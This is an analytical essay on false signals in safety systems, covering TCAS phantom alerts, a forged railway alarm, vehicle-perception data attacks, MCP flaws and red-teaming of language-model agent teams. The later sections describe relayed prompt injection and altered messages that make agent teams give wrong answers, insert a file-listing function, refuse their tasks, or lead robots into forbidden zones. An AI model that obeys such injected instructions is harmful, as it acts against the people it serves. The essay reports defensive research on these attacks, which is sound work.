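The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last safeguard against a mid-air collision. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each aircraft's unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply. The unit calculates another aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, reads its altitude from the reply, and uses an antenna to estimate its direction, with an error of up to 27 degrees. If the other aircraft comes too close, the crew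 gets a traffic advisory, which is only a warning. If the danger grows, the crew gets a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate opposite manoeuvres by radio.

Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. This rule was less clear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over the German town of Überlingen. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004. The jets were approaching each other at 36,000 feet, and a single controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, noticed the conflict late.

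| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

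The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board died. The Tupolev's co-pilot had pointed out that the TCAS order was to climb, and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered, and he also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left.

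The controller's instruction would probably have taken the Tupolev safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and the two aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU found that the Tupolev's crew should have followed TCAS, but it also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as a main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid.

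A simple model shows why leaving the choice to each crew is dangerous. Suppose two pilots independently do the opposite of their TCAS orders in a share q of encounters. The aircraft move in the same direction when exactly one pilot does this, with probability 2q(1 − q). If q is 10%, that happens in 18% of encounters. The aircraft still move apart if both pilots defy their orders, so the danger comes from the two crews following different sources.

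In October 2002 the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation standards, require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. The organisation later changed its rules to do so. Unconditional obedience reduces q to zero if everyone complies, but it also means a false order moves an aircraft as surely as a true one. When the other aircraft is a phantom, obeying adds risk without any benefit, because there is no other pilot whose move needs matching.

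### Alerts with no aircraft near Washington

For just over three hours on the morning of 1 March 2025, crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received collision alerts for an aircraft that was not there. Longo and colleagues reconstructed the events from recorded radio calls and data broadcast by the crews' aircraft. Eight airliners received resolution advisories ordering them to descend, and three of them broke off their landings. Two more crews received only traffic advisories.

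Other sources give different counts. In a letter, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) mention ten resolution advisories, some to Coast Guard aircraft, and three aborted landings. Shepardson (2025) reports in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* that interference affected at least a dozen flights.

The crews were flying low, at about 1,200 feet according to two pilots. The alerts showed the other aircraft at a median reported distance of 370 metres, which an airliner on approach covers in about five seconds. According to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025), one crew told the tower that "there was something diving straight onto us". No crew saw another aircraft, although visibility was at least three nautical miles, and the tower had no radar trace of one. The rule required pilots to act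 on the alerts before using either of these independent checks.

American officials soon blamed counter-drone equipment. At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing such equipment on the radio band that TCAS uses, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had warned them against using it. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this. According to the House letter, which draws on FAA briefings, the FAA's analysis of radio signals traced the alerts to Secret Service equipment at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved this equipment on conditions that the Secret Service allegedly broke, and was not told that it would be switched on.

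The Secret Service told FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing in the National Capital Region" that day. That denial covers only testing, and the equipment could have been running for another reason. The House letter, written after the denial, treats the Secret Service's responsibility as established and asks whether the agency was running a test or responding to a possible drone.

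Longo and colleagues argue that a deliberate attack caused the alerts. They rule out faulty equipment on the aircraft because airliners from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, all behaved the same way. Each alert gave the phantom's distance from an airliner, which places the phantom somewhere on a circle around that airliner. If it had been stationary, the circles should have met at one point, but they did not. Either something flew alongside one airliner after another, or the distances were false. An ordinary aircraft that close would have been visible, and a drone would have had to keep pace at 80 metres a second while holding the same altitude throughout. They conclude that a transmitter on the ground was sending replies that imitated an aircraft.

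This is good evidence for false replies, but it does not show that an attacker sent them. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that a counter-drone system could create phantom traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area. They estimate that the transmitter was about 900 metres from the centre of P-56B, a restricted zone around the US Naval Observatory, which includes the vice president's residence. That location fits the FAA's account at least as well as it fits an attack. They suggest that a hostile state might have chosen the spot to cast suspicion on the US government, but their data do not test this idea.

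The researchers also showed in a shielded laboratory enclosure that false replies could make a phantom seem 1.9 kilometres closer than the transmitter was. This shows that an attack is feasible, but it is not evidence that one took place.

The simplest explanation that fits the published evidence is that government counter-drone equipment transmitted signals that TCAS units registered as an aircraft. It is less clear whether the equipment did so by accident. Of the 110 alert messages the aircraft broadcast, 106 gave the phantom's altitude as 2,300 feet. Random interference would be unlikely to produce the same altitude so consistently, so the signals probably had the structure of a real reply. Neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, had published an explanation when Longo and colleagues wrote their paper.

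The crews would have received the same order to descend whatever the transmitter was for. The agreement between eight crews was weak evidence that the aircraft existed, because it probably came from a shared fault.

The events also weaken an earlier assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. After researchers triggered false TCAS alerts in a laboratory, the agency advised that such interference was unlikely outside a laboratory and that no remedy was available. If a ground transmitter caused the Washington alerts, then false replies disrupted a major airport for three hours, regardless of who sent them.

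Longo and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is to locate the transmitter using data that aircraft already broadcast during an alert. Their program starts with many possible locations and gives more weight to those that fit each new alert. In simulations of the kind of false reply they think most likely, its estimates had a median error of 855 metres. For the Washington alerts, it narrowed the search to about 4.3 square kilometres within 40 minutes of the first alert, after two aircraft had been affected. The method assumes one stationary transmitter, and a much larger search area is a sign that this assumption is wrong. In simulations with a moving transmitter, the median search area grew from about 5 to 155 square kilometres.

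Finding the transmitter does not help a crew in the seconds after an alert. A controller who knows that the alerts are false can warn pilots but cannot override a resolution advisory. Longo and colleagues warn that repeated false alerts could also lead pilots to hesitate. If some pilots disobeyed genuine advisories as a result, q would rise again, and so would the danger that the rule was meant to remove.

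### A false alarm on Taiwan's high-speed railway

Late in the evening of 5 April 2026, an emergency signal called a General Alarm went out over the internal radio system of Taiwan's high-speed railway. According to The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains*, the signal appeared to come from a station employee but came from a 23-year-old student. The trains, which travel at up to 300 kilometres an hour, stopped, and the disruption lasted 48 minutes. The reported harm was a delay for hundreds of passengers travelling home from a holiday.

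Accounts differ on how many trains stopped and whether they stopped automatically. *Taiwan High-Speed Rail Emergency Braking Hack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that three trains stopped at once and a fourth received the same instruction shortly afterwards, so counts of three and four can both be right. It also says that the alarm forced train operators to stop the trains. heise's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* says that the trains stopped automatically, but also that they were "automatically instructed" to make a manual emergency stop. Most likely, the alarm reached the trains automatically and the drivers then braked, as their procedure required.

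According to heise, the railway discovered the deception when the control centre called back to confirm the alarm. The person who answered gave contradictory replies and then switched off the radio. Staff also found that the alarm matched none of the railway's assigned radios. Service resumed once they had confirmed that the tracks were safe.

The railway's radio settings had not changed in 19 years, so anyone who learned them could keep using them. The Next Web describes the settings as cryptographic keys, while heise reports that it is unclear whether the system used encryption. In either case, the receivers could not distinguish the student's radio from an employee's.

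The student's intent is also in dispute. The defence said the button was pressed by accident while the radio was in the student's pocket. Police, who had found 11 handheld radios and other equipment, were unconvinced. An accident would make little difference to the safety question, because the radio could stop trains only if someone had first set it up to pass as one of the railway's own.

Stopping was still the right response for a driver who could not tell whether the alarm was genuine. Suppose that ignoring a genuine alarm does 1,000 times as much harm as stopping for a false one. Stopping is then worthwhile even if only one alarm in 500 is genuine. This makes the rule easy to abuse, because an attacker only needs to send an alarm that might be genuine, and is sure to cause a delay with little effort. Someone who sent false alarms often enough could make the rule too disruptive to keep,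 or lead drivers to take genuine alarms less seriously.

Stopping a train also carries some risk, because hard braking from high speed can injure passengers and the train may come to rest somewhere that is difficult to evacuate. But a stopped train usually gives the control centre time to find out what happened. An airliner cannot stop and wait, so its crew has to choose a direction before anyone can check the alert. The railway could therefore keep its rule of stopping first and focus on making alarms harder to forge and quicker to cancel.

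### Requests passed between software agents

In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin published an account of weaknesses in software that AI agents use at companies and public bodies. The software follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. An agent sends a request to a program called an MCP server, which carries it out, for example by fetching a document.

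*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some servers took a web address from an agent and sent a request there without checking where it led. Anyone who could influence the agent could therefore make the server contact internal systems that outsiders cannot normally reach. Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang fixed the flaw after Mohiuddin reported it. Mohiuddin also reported problems in five US federal government servers, including one for veterans' claims, and those problems were still unfixed in early October.

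The evidence is strongest for the Google case, where a public security notice describes the flaw, rates its severity 8.0 out of 10 and credits Mohiuddin with finding it. Details of the JPMorgan and Weaviate cases come mainly from Mohiuddin's account. Such a flaw can easily appear. JPMorgan's server, for example, had two tools for fetching documents, but only one checked each address against an approved list before fetching it.

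A second claim is that attackers can exploit the trust between agents. In the May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting*, Mohiuddin describes an attacker who gets in through one communication protocol and then exploits another protocol's trust in messages from inside the organisation. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which one reads a malicious instruction and passes it on as an ordinary task. The next agent carries it out because it came from another agent in the chain, although it might have refused the same request from an unknown source.

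The flaws that the five organisations fixed show only that a server would act on a bad address once an agent supplied it. For harm to occur, an attacker must first get an agent to supply that address, and in the relay account at least one more agent must pass the instruction on. Each step is plausible, but the attack works only if all of them succeed. Laboratory attacks on whole teams of language-model agents are better evidence about relaying.

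Security specialists also disagree about whether this is a new kind of attack. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec regards it as a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. The dispute is partly about names, but it has some practical importance because ordinary defences against prompt injection may focus on outside material and miss messages from other internal agents.

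The reports describe exploitable weaknesses, not actual thefts or damage. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, a French account, calls the attacks proofs of concept, or demonstrations that a weakness is real. The severity scores measure how much damage a flaw could do, so Google's 8.0 does not mean that anyone suffered serious harm. The security company Rapid7 also fixed a flaw, which scored only 2.7. In a technical draft on MCP security, Mohiuddin reports that an automated scanner for such flaws worked on purpose-built test systems, and leaves trials on systems in real use for later.

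Mohiuddin argues that the problem comes from the way people build these servers, since unrelated organisations made the same mistake. The repeated finding supports this, and Mohiuddin had predicted it in May. But a handful of cases does not show how common the flaw is without a count of the servers Mohiuddin examined and found sound.

The fault in these servers was in ordinary written code, so it could be corrected without retraining any model, even though the agents sending the requests may run on learned models. Google's fix restricts which network addresses its server may contact, so a bad request fails even when a trusted agent sends it. A server can make this check before every request with almost no delay, while a pilot with five seconds to act cannot make a comparable one.

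## What can false data do to vehicles that share what they see?

Cars with radio links can share what their sensors detect, which engineers call collaborative perception. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road from behind a parked van that blocks an approaching car's view. A car coming the other way can see the pedestrian, and its message gives the first car time to brake. False data can leave the first car unaware of the pedestrian, or make a car brake for a danger that does not exist.

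### How cars combine their views

Most of this research uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of data that cars can exchange. Raw points keep the most detail but need a lot of bandwidth. Features, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes from the points, are more compact. A list of detected objects, each with a box marking its position and size, needs the least bandwidth but leaves out anything the sender's detector missed.

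Researchers mostly study cars that share features, which are numbers a neural network computes from sensor data. Each car computes a grid of features covering the ground around it and broadcasts the grid along with its own position. The receiver lines up the incoming grids with its own, merges them (for example, by averaging the numbers at each location), and runs a second network on the result to find objects. It repeats this ten to twenty times a second. Because the receiver merges the grids before it looks for objects, a false grid can disrupt its detection of even those objects that its own sensors see clearly.

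In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of sharing in simulated traffic. They used average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses objects, reports objects that do not exist or places them badly. A car scored 56.4 on its own and 80.7 when it shared features with others. The score covers all the objects in the test, so the gain for hidden pedestrians alone could be larger or smaller.

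### Small changes to shared features

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of the danger. One vehicle in each group changed the numbers in its grid to make the receiver miss real objects and detect false ones. The changes were so small that the altered message was hard to tell from the original. Random changes of the same size had no effect. The table gives average precision under a stricter rule for how accurately a box must fit.

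| Vehicles, including the attacker | No attack | One attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 |

The attack weakened as more honest vehicles joined because each extra grid reduced the influence of the false one. Even so, a group of five honest vehicles and one attacker did worse than two honest vehicles. In a group of six, three attackers who coordinated their changes cut the score to 35.1.

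Merging by median instead of mean raised the attacked six-vehicle group's score from 76.2 to 86.3, but lowered its score without an attack from 92.9 to 90.8. Retraining the network on attacked messages worked better, restoring the two-vehicle score to 83.4 against the same kind of attack.

The strongest attacks relied on knowing the receiver's network. Attackers who had to train a substitute network could barely lower the two-vehicle score until they intercepted samples of real messages, which let them lower it to about 72. But cars that exchange features often run the same network, so an attacker may be able to study it in their own car.

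### From a half-metre shift to hard braking

A lower precision score does not necessarily mean dangerous driving. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) traces the effects of false data from the message to the receiving car's braking. The attacker controls one legitimate car and knows the object-detection network, but not the receiver's software for tracking objects, predicting their movement or planning a route.

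The attacker slightly shifts a real car's apparent position instead of inventing a new car. An invented car is fairly easy to detect because other vehicles can see that the ground where it supposedly sits is empty. A real car that appears half a metre from its true position is harder to detect because its false outline still mostly overlaps the real one.

False data makes the receiver's detector place a car in the next lane slightly too close, and the error grows to as much as half a metre over three frames. The tracking software links these detections and registers sideways movement. At ten frames a second, a half-metre drift looks like a sideways speed of about 1.7 metres a second. The prediction software extends that movement about two seconds ahead, which shifts the car's predicted position by about 3.3 metres, roughly the width of a lane. The planning software then brakes because the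 car seems to be cutting in. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the typical error in the predicted path was 3 to 5 metres.

The tests used two collections of driving data, one simulated and one recorded by real vehicles and roadside sensors. The main result is that the attack caused detection errors in over 90% of attempts. In the simulated data, the detected box moved closer to the attacker's chosen position in 94% to 98% of attempts and overlapped that position well in 75% to 94%. In the real recordings, the figures were 86% and 76%.

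The second headline figure, unsafe behaviour in up to 50% of scenarios, comes from simulation and is based on predictions. Zhang and colleagues counted a scenario as unsafe if the receiver's software predicted that the other car would come within 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking. This happened in 19% to 50% of simulated scenarios, depending on the detection network and the attacker's knowledge, but in only 7% to 11% of the real recordings. The difference may be partly because the cars in the recordings were further apart, with an average predicted gap before the attack of about 7 metres, compared with under 5 in simulation. No car braked in either test, because recorded traffic cannot react.

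They therefore repeated the attack in a driving simulator where the receiver could respond. It braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs, slowing by an average of 11.7 kilometres an hour in one second, about half its speed. This was firm braking, but well short of an emergency stop. In ten other runs, a stopped car partly blocked the lane, and the attacker made it appear to be out of the way. The receiver braked late in four of them, and in the worst case it was a tenth of a second from a collision.

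With only 12 runs, the true rate of false braking could plausibly be from about 43% to 95%. The simulator test had only two connected cars, so every message the receiver got came from the attacker. In separate tests of single frames, however, adding up to three honest vehicles weakened the attack only slightly. This attacker could send much stronger values that outweighed the honest data, while Tu and colleagues' attacker had to keep every change small. The attack needs a suitable car near the receiver. Nobody has tested it on commercial driving software.

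Existing defences caught at most about 13% of these attacks when set to raise a false alarm in 5% of clean cases, compared with 5% for random guessing. Many of these defences compare whole grids of about 140,000 locations, while the attack changes well under 1% of those locations. Zhang and colleagues' defence compares only the area around objects that could affect driving. It caught 58% to 84% of attacks in the simulated scenarios and about half in the real recordings. But when the attacker kept the false data at normal strength, the defence caught only 9% to 15% of single-frame attacks in simulation, and 42% to 68% of all these single-frame attacks still moved the box close to the intended position.

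### Turning a defence against an honest vehicle

Many defences compare vehicles' reports and distrust the one that disagrees. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this rule to exclude an honest vehicle, an attack they call trust poisoning. The attacker can do this without a false message, by placing a specially shaped object on the road. A lidar detector tends to miss the object from directly behind but recognises it as a car from the side. An honest vehicle behind the object reports empty road where its neighbours report a car, so the defence discounts that vehicle's data. If only that vehicle could see a pedestrian behind a van, the pedestrian disappears from the others' shared view.

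One of the tested defences, MATE, updates a trust score for each vehicle over ten frames. In simulated traffic, it marked the honest vehicle as untrustworthy in 88% of scenarios with the object and 13% of scenarios with an ordinary car in its place. In real recordings the figures were 55% and 28%, so MATE often rejected an honest vehicle even when nobody was attacking.

Average precision fell less, from 87.1 to 83.0 in the simulated MATE test, partly because MATE reduces a distrusted vehicle's influence without removing it. Excluding the targeted vehicle from every frame would lower average precision by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the detection system. Even a small drop in the average can include the loss of the one object that matters, and an attacker can choose a place where the honest vehicle has a useful view that no other vehicle has.

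The physical evidence is limited. Liu and colleagues built two full-size prototypes and confirmed that a detector missed them from behind and recognised them from the side. Nothing moved during these tests, which took place on a closed road, and they built the shape that worked best against MATE only as a 1:35 model. The attacker also needs to study the detector and the defence in advance, then keep the object almost directly in front of the targeted vehicle.

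A less sensitive defence can miss attacks. ROBOSAC compares whole lists of detected objects, and one disagreement hardly changes a list, so it rarely excluded the honest vehicle. For much the same reason, it caught no more than 5% of Zhang and colleagues' shifted cars.

Liu and colleagues propose that each vehicle check its own data and mark areas where it is unsure, so that others ignore those areas when deciding how far to trust it. This cut the 88% figure to 29%. However, a compromised vehicle could mark an area as uncertain and leave out a real object there without losing trust.

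### When any vehicle may be compromised

Comparing data from different vehicles also fails when most of them are compromised. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed a defence that instead compares new data with what the receiver detected a moment earlier. It does not assume that even the receiver's own sensor data is correct.

Traffic changes little between frames, so most objects in one frame should match objects in the next. If two frames contain A and B objects, with M matches between them, their similarity is M/(A + B − M). Yu and colleagues found that similarity was around 0.8 in normal traffic and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. When it drops below 0.35, the receiver splits the vehicles into two groups, merges each group's data separately and compares each result with the last good frame. Every vehicle in a group gains credit if the group passes, so a compromised vehicle gains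 none as long as its data makes its group fail.

The share of checks that pass also indicates how many vehicles are compromised. A random group excludes all k compromised vehicles with probability 1/2ᵏ, so if a share η of checks pass, k is about log₂(1/η). For example, if a quarter of the checks pass, two vehicles are probably compromised.

With five vehicles, up to four of them compromised, the method found every compromised one in fewer than five frames on average. It wrongly excluded 6% of honest vehicles when two were compromised, and none in the other main tests. Larger groups took much longer, about 100 frames (10 seconds at ten frames a second) for 15 vehicles and up to 500 frames (50 seconds) for 20.

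Yu and colleagues report their main precision results for two compromised vehicles out of five. Without a defence, attacks cut average precision from 80.7 to between 10.7 and 17.0, below the 56.4 that a car achieves using only its own data. With the defence, average precision was between 68.8 and 71.9, so the receiving car kept between half and two thirds of its gain from sharing. With four of the five vehicles compromised, even perfect detection would leave only one honest vehicle's view.

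This requires the extra assumption that the first frame is correct, which gives the receiver a trusted reference without the honest majority that the certificates discussed later need. At least one vehicle must also be honest, so the title means that any vehicle may lie, but not all of them at once.

The defence also reacts only when an attack changes a large part of the scene. If an attacker removes one pedestrian from a scene with ten objects, the similarity is 9/(10 + 9 − 9), or 0.9, and the defence does not react. Yu and colleagues argue that an attack too small to trigger the check has not seriously affected perception. That is reasonable if perception is measured by average precision, but a vehicle that misses one pedestrian could still hit them. Zhang and colleagues' half-metre shifts might also be too small to trigger the check. Small changes could also accumulate, because the defence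 uses each accepted frame to judge the next one.

### What a car gives up by ignoring others

A car can avoid all of these attacks by using only its own sensors, but its cruise control then has to leave a longer gap behind the car ahead. Adaptive cruise control uses onboard sensors to keep a set time gap. The cooperative version adds messages about what cars ahead are doing, so a follower can respond sooner and drive closer. *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2021) cites a typical system that keeps a gap of 0.55 seconds with messages and 1.2 seconds without them.

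In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation*, Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026) designed a controller that widens the time gap between cars when the network gets worse. In their tests, a car needed a gap of 1.2 seconds without messages and aimed for 0.8 seconds with them. If a car uses data from the two cars ahead, its own gap plus that of the car in front must be at least 1.2 seconds plus the message delay. Two gaps of 0.8 seconds add up to 1.6, so the car can keep its 0.8-second gap for delays of up to 0.4 seconds. At 0.6 seconds, the longest delay they allowed for, it must widen its gap to 1.0 second.

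The last two columns of the table are calculations for a speed of 30 metres a second, with 6 metres of road for each car and the space it keeps when stationary.

| Information available | Time gap | Following distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, 2021 example | 0.55 s | 16.5 m | 4,800 |
| Messages, Böhm and colleagues | 0.8 s | 24 m | 3,600 |
| Messages delayed by 0.6 s, Böhm and colleagues | 1.0 s | 30 m | 3,000 |
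| Onboard sensors only | 1.2 s | 36 m | 2,570 |

Ignoring messages would therefore cut the road's capacity by 29% compared with Böhm and colleagues' normal gap, or by 46% compared with the shorter one. These are upper limits, because they assume that every car has the system and that traffic flows perfectly. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues added radio links to a commercial cruise control system and also expected shorter gaps to let more cars use the road. But *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) warns that traffic simulations differ from real deployment. It also warns of congested radio links in cities where many cars communicate, which would be a shared fault.

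A car that is following closely because it relies on messages cannot safely stop using them at once. At 30 metres a second, it has to drop back 12 metres to widen its gap from 0.8 seconds to 1.2. If it drives 2 metres a second slower than the car ahead, that takes six seconds, during which it is too close to rely on its own sensors alone. Böhm and colleagues proved that their controller stays stable as delays vary and avoids collisions once the gaps have settled, but they left safety while the gaps are changing for future work. Their physical tests used four one-tenth-scale cars moving at about a metre a second.

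Their controller also widens the gap only when messages are delayed or the connection is lost. If a compromised sender's false messages arrive on time, the follower keeps the 0.8-second gap, which leaves it less room to recover from a mistake than if it had never used messages.

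## Do teams of language-model agents have the same weakness?

False messages can also mislead teams of language-model agents, and ordinary language gives an attacker more ways to do so. The false messages sent to learned policies and cars were mostly reports, such as a position or a distance, but a sentence can also be an instruction. A warehouse robot might receive the report "aisle 4 is clear", the instruction "go into aisle 4", or the message "the supervisor has cleared you for aisle 4", which is worded as a report but works as permission.

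A car's control program uses a reported distance only as a distance, but a language model reads its owner's rules, its task and its teammates' messages all as text. It depends largely on its training to tell which text it should obey and which it should only take into account.

An agent may also accept a message from a teammate that it would reject from a stranger, as reports on the MCP flaws described. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone without authority can get it to use its own authority on their behalf. The relayed message doesn't have to be an instruction, because a teammate can repeat the claim used to justify an unsafe request in an ordinary progress report.

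### Messages altered between agents

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested an attacker who knew the team's task but not its structure, and who could interfere only with the messages sent to one agent. The attacker used a language model to write instructions for that agent and revise them as the conversation went on. A digital signature would expose this kind of interference.

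The teams ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used two software frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. They answered multiple-choice questions in biology and physics and solved short programming problems. The attacker tried to make the team either refuse the task or produce a particular unwanted output, which was a wrong answer label or a program with an added function that listed the computer's files. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the team's final output matched the attacker's aim. It was above 40% in all 64 combinations of framework, task, team structure and aim. The table gives some of the AutoGen results.

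| Team structure | Wrong label, biology | Added function, programming | Refusal, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree of six agents | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Three agents in open discussion | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Four agents with random links | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

In a chain, each agent receives messages only from the one before it, so no agent can compare a corrupted answer with another answer. Discussion let the other agents object to an obviously wrong label. It did not help with the added function, probably because the program still solved the problem and the other agents had little reason to object.

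Discussion also helped less when the attack came late. The attack's success rate for wrong labels rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker targeted the last of the three speakers instead of the second. The attack's wording also affected its success, which can't happen with purely numerical messages. The least persuasive version of the attack on the second speaker succeeded 13.6% of the time.

He and colleagues then tested two existing systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of tasks, whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded against the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of tasks against the chief technology officer and the programmer. He and colleagues attribute the failed attacks to ChatDev's rules on what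 each phase of work must produce. An agent with a narrowly defined output can pass on little else, like the traffic agents that could choose from only four messages.

### Robot teams led by language models

Robots can turn false text into physical actions. In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (August 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues tested this with simulated teams of four-legged robots, joined by drones in one task. A language model chose each robot's actions, such as moving, sending a message or using a camera.

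| Task | Team | Example of an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse patrol | 6 ground robots | Leaving an assigned zone |
| Hospital work | 3 ground robots | Using a camera in a private area |
| Hazardous cargo escort | 5 ground robots | Breaking formation |
| Air and ground patrol | 6 ground robots, 3 drones | Entering a forbidden zone |
| Item handoff | 8 ground robots | Giving an item to the wrong robot |

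In the first three tasks, the robots coordinated only by messaging each other. The last two tasks used two other designs. In one, a central planner proposed an initial plan and the robots then worked out the details among themselves. In the other, the planner assigned the work throughout and the robots sent it feedback.

Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. An outsider could only talk to one robot and had to get it to pass a claim on. An insider controlled one robot and could send messages in its name, which makes that robot a compromised sender. They ran each test once with safety rules in the robots' instructions and once without.

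The paper's three headline figures come from different designs and do not all measure the same thing. The first, the endorsement rate, is the share of cases in which the first robot put the outsider's claim into an internal message and at least one other robot then accepted, used or repeated it. In the teams that only messaged each other, this rate averaged 96.7% without safety rules and 92.9% with them. It measures the spread of a claim, which may not lead to an unsafe action. After endorsement, the attacker's follow-up messages had an effect in every case, but "effect" includes either passing the claim on or acting on it.

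The other two figures are percentages of unsafe action slots, which are specific violations that Huang and colleagues defined in advance, such as a particular robot leaving its zone. The second figure, an unsafe-action success rate of 97.8%, matches 44 slots out of 45 in the air and ground patrol, a result that both GPT-3.5-Turbo and the Chinese model Qwen3 reached under the initial-plan design with safety rules. The third figure, 88.3%, matches 53 slots out of 60 in the item handoff, with the planner in charge, GPT-3.5-Turbo as the model and no safety rules. These two figures are results for particular models and tasks, while the first is an average, so ranking the three would not show which design is safest.

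Both planner designs ran the same tasks, so their results are directly comparable. The table shows the average share of slots in which an outsider caused a violation when the robots had safety rules.

| Task | Design | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air and ground patrol | Initial plan only | 98% | 69% | 98% |
| Air and ground patrol | Planner in charge | 16% | 20% | 7% |
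| Item handoff | Initial plan only | 37% | 17% | 17% |
| Item handoff | Planner in charge | 38% | 2% | 13% |

Keeping the planner in charge helped a lot on patrol but much less in the handoff, where attacks already succeeded less often. Huang and colleagues think the handoff was harder to attack because robots had to match items and receivers using evidence from their own inspections. Teams without a planner did worst on average, but they worked on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

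Safety rules helped individual robots much more than they helped teams. In tests of single robots, adding the rules raised the average security score from 65.5 to 91.4 out of 100, and Qwen3 scored 98.3 on the warehouse patrol. Under the same rules, a whole Qwen3 team attacked by an outsider on that patrol committed an average of 5.6 of the 6 possible violations, so testing agents one at a time would have missed most of this danger.

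Insiders did more harm than outsiders on average, with some exceptions. When GPT-4o robots had safety rules and used the initial-plan design on the air and ground patrol, an insider caused none of 40 possible violations, while an outsider caused 31 of 45.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3, which were well behind the best models available in 2026. They chose these models because commercial robots had used them, so the results are relevant to those robots but provide little evidence about newer models. They left for future work tests with larger teams of real robots, which have sensor errors and network delays.

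### Checking the source and support of claims

Huang and colleagues also built a check that examines where a claim came from and what evidence supports it. If the evidence is good enough, the message passes unchanged. Otherwise, the check adds a warning about what the claim does not prove, such as that an area is clear or that someone has given approval. The receiver still gets the message and decides what to do.

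The check cut the violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%, averaged over three designs and both kinds of attacker. The number of slots with a violation fell from 81 to 45. The rate fell most against an outsider under the initial-plan design, from 87.5% to 37.5%. Against an insider under the same design, it fell only from 66.7% to 54.2%.

In some cases, robots repeated the attacker's claim more often with the check than without it. When an insider attacked the warehouse patrol, later messages matched the claim in 38.9% of cases with the check and in none without it, yet the violation rate fell from 100% to 55.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the robots repeated the claim but marked it as unverified. Measuring only how often a claim spread would have made the check look harmful here.

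The test used only one model (Qwen3), one task for each design and three runs per setting. Huang and colleagues report no results for teams that were not under attack, so we cannot tell how often the warnings would make robots hesitate over true messages. They also did not test an attacker who adapts to the check by supplying false evidence.

### Links that carry internal states instead of text

Language models can also communicate without words. The sender passes some of its internal numbers through a small neural network, called a link, that converts them into input the receiver can use. This saves the time and computing power needed to write and read text, but people cannot read the messages.

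In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026), Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer compared such links with text. They trained the links on ordinary mathematics problems and left the language models unchanged. They then measured harmful compliance, a score from 0 to 100 for how far a team carries out a user's harmful requests, averaged over four standard tests.

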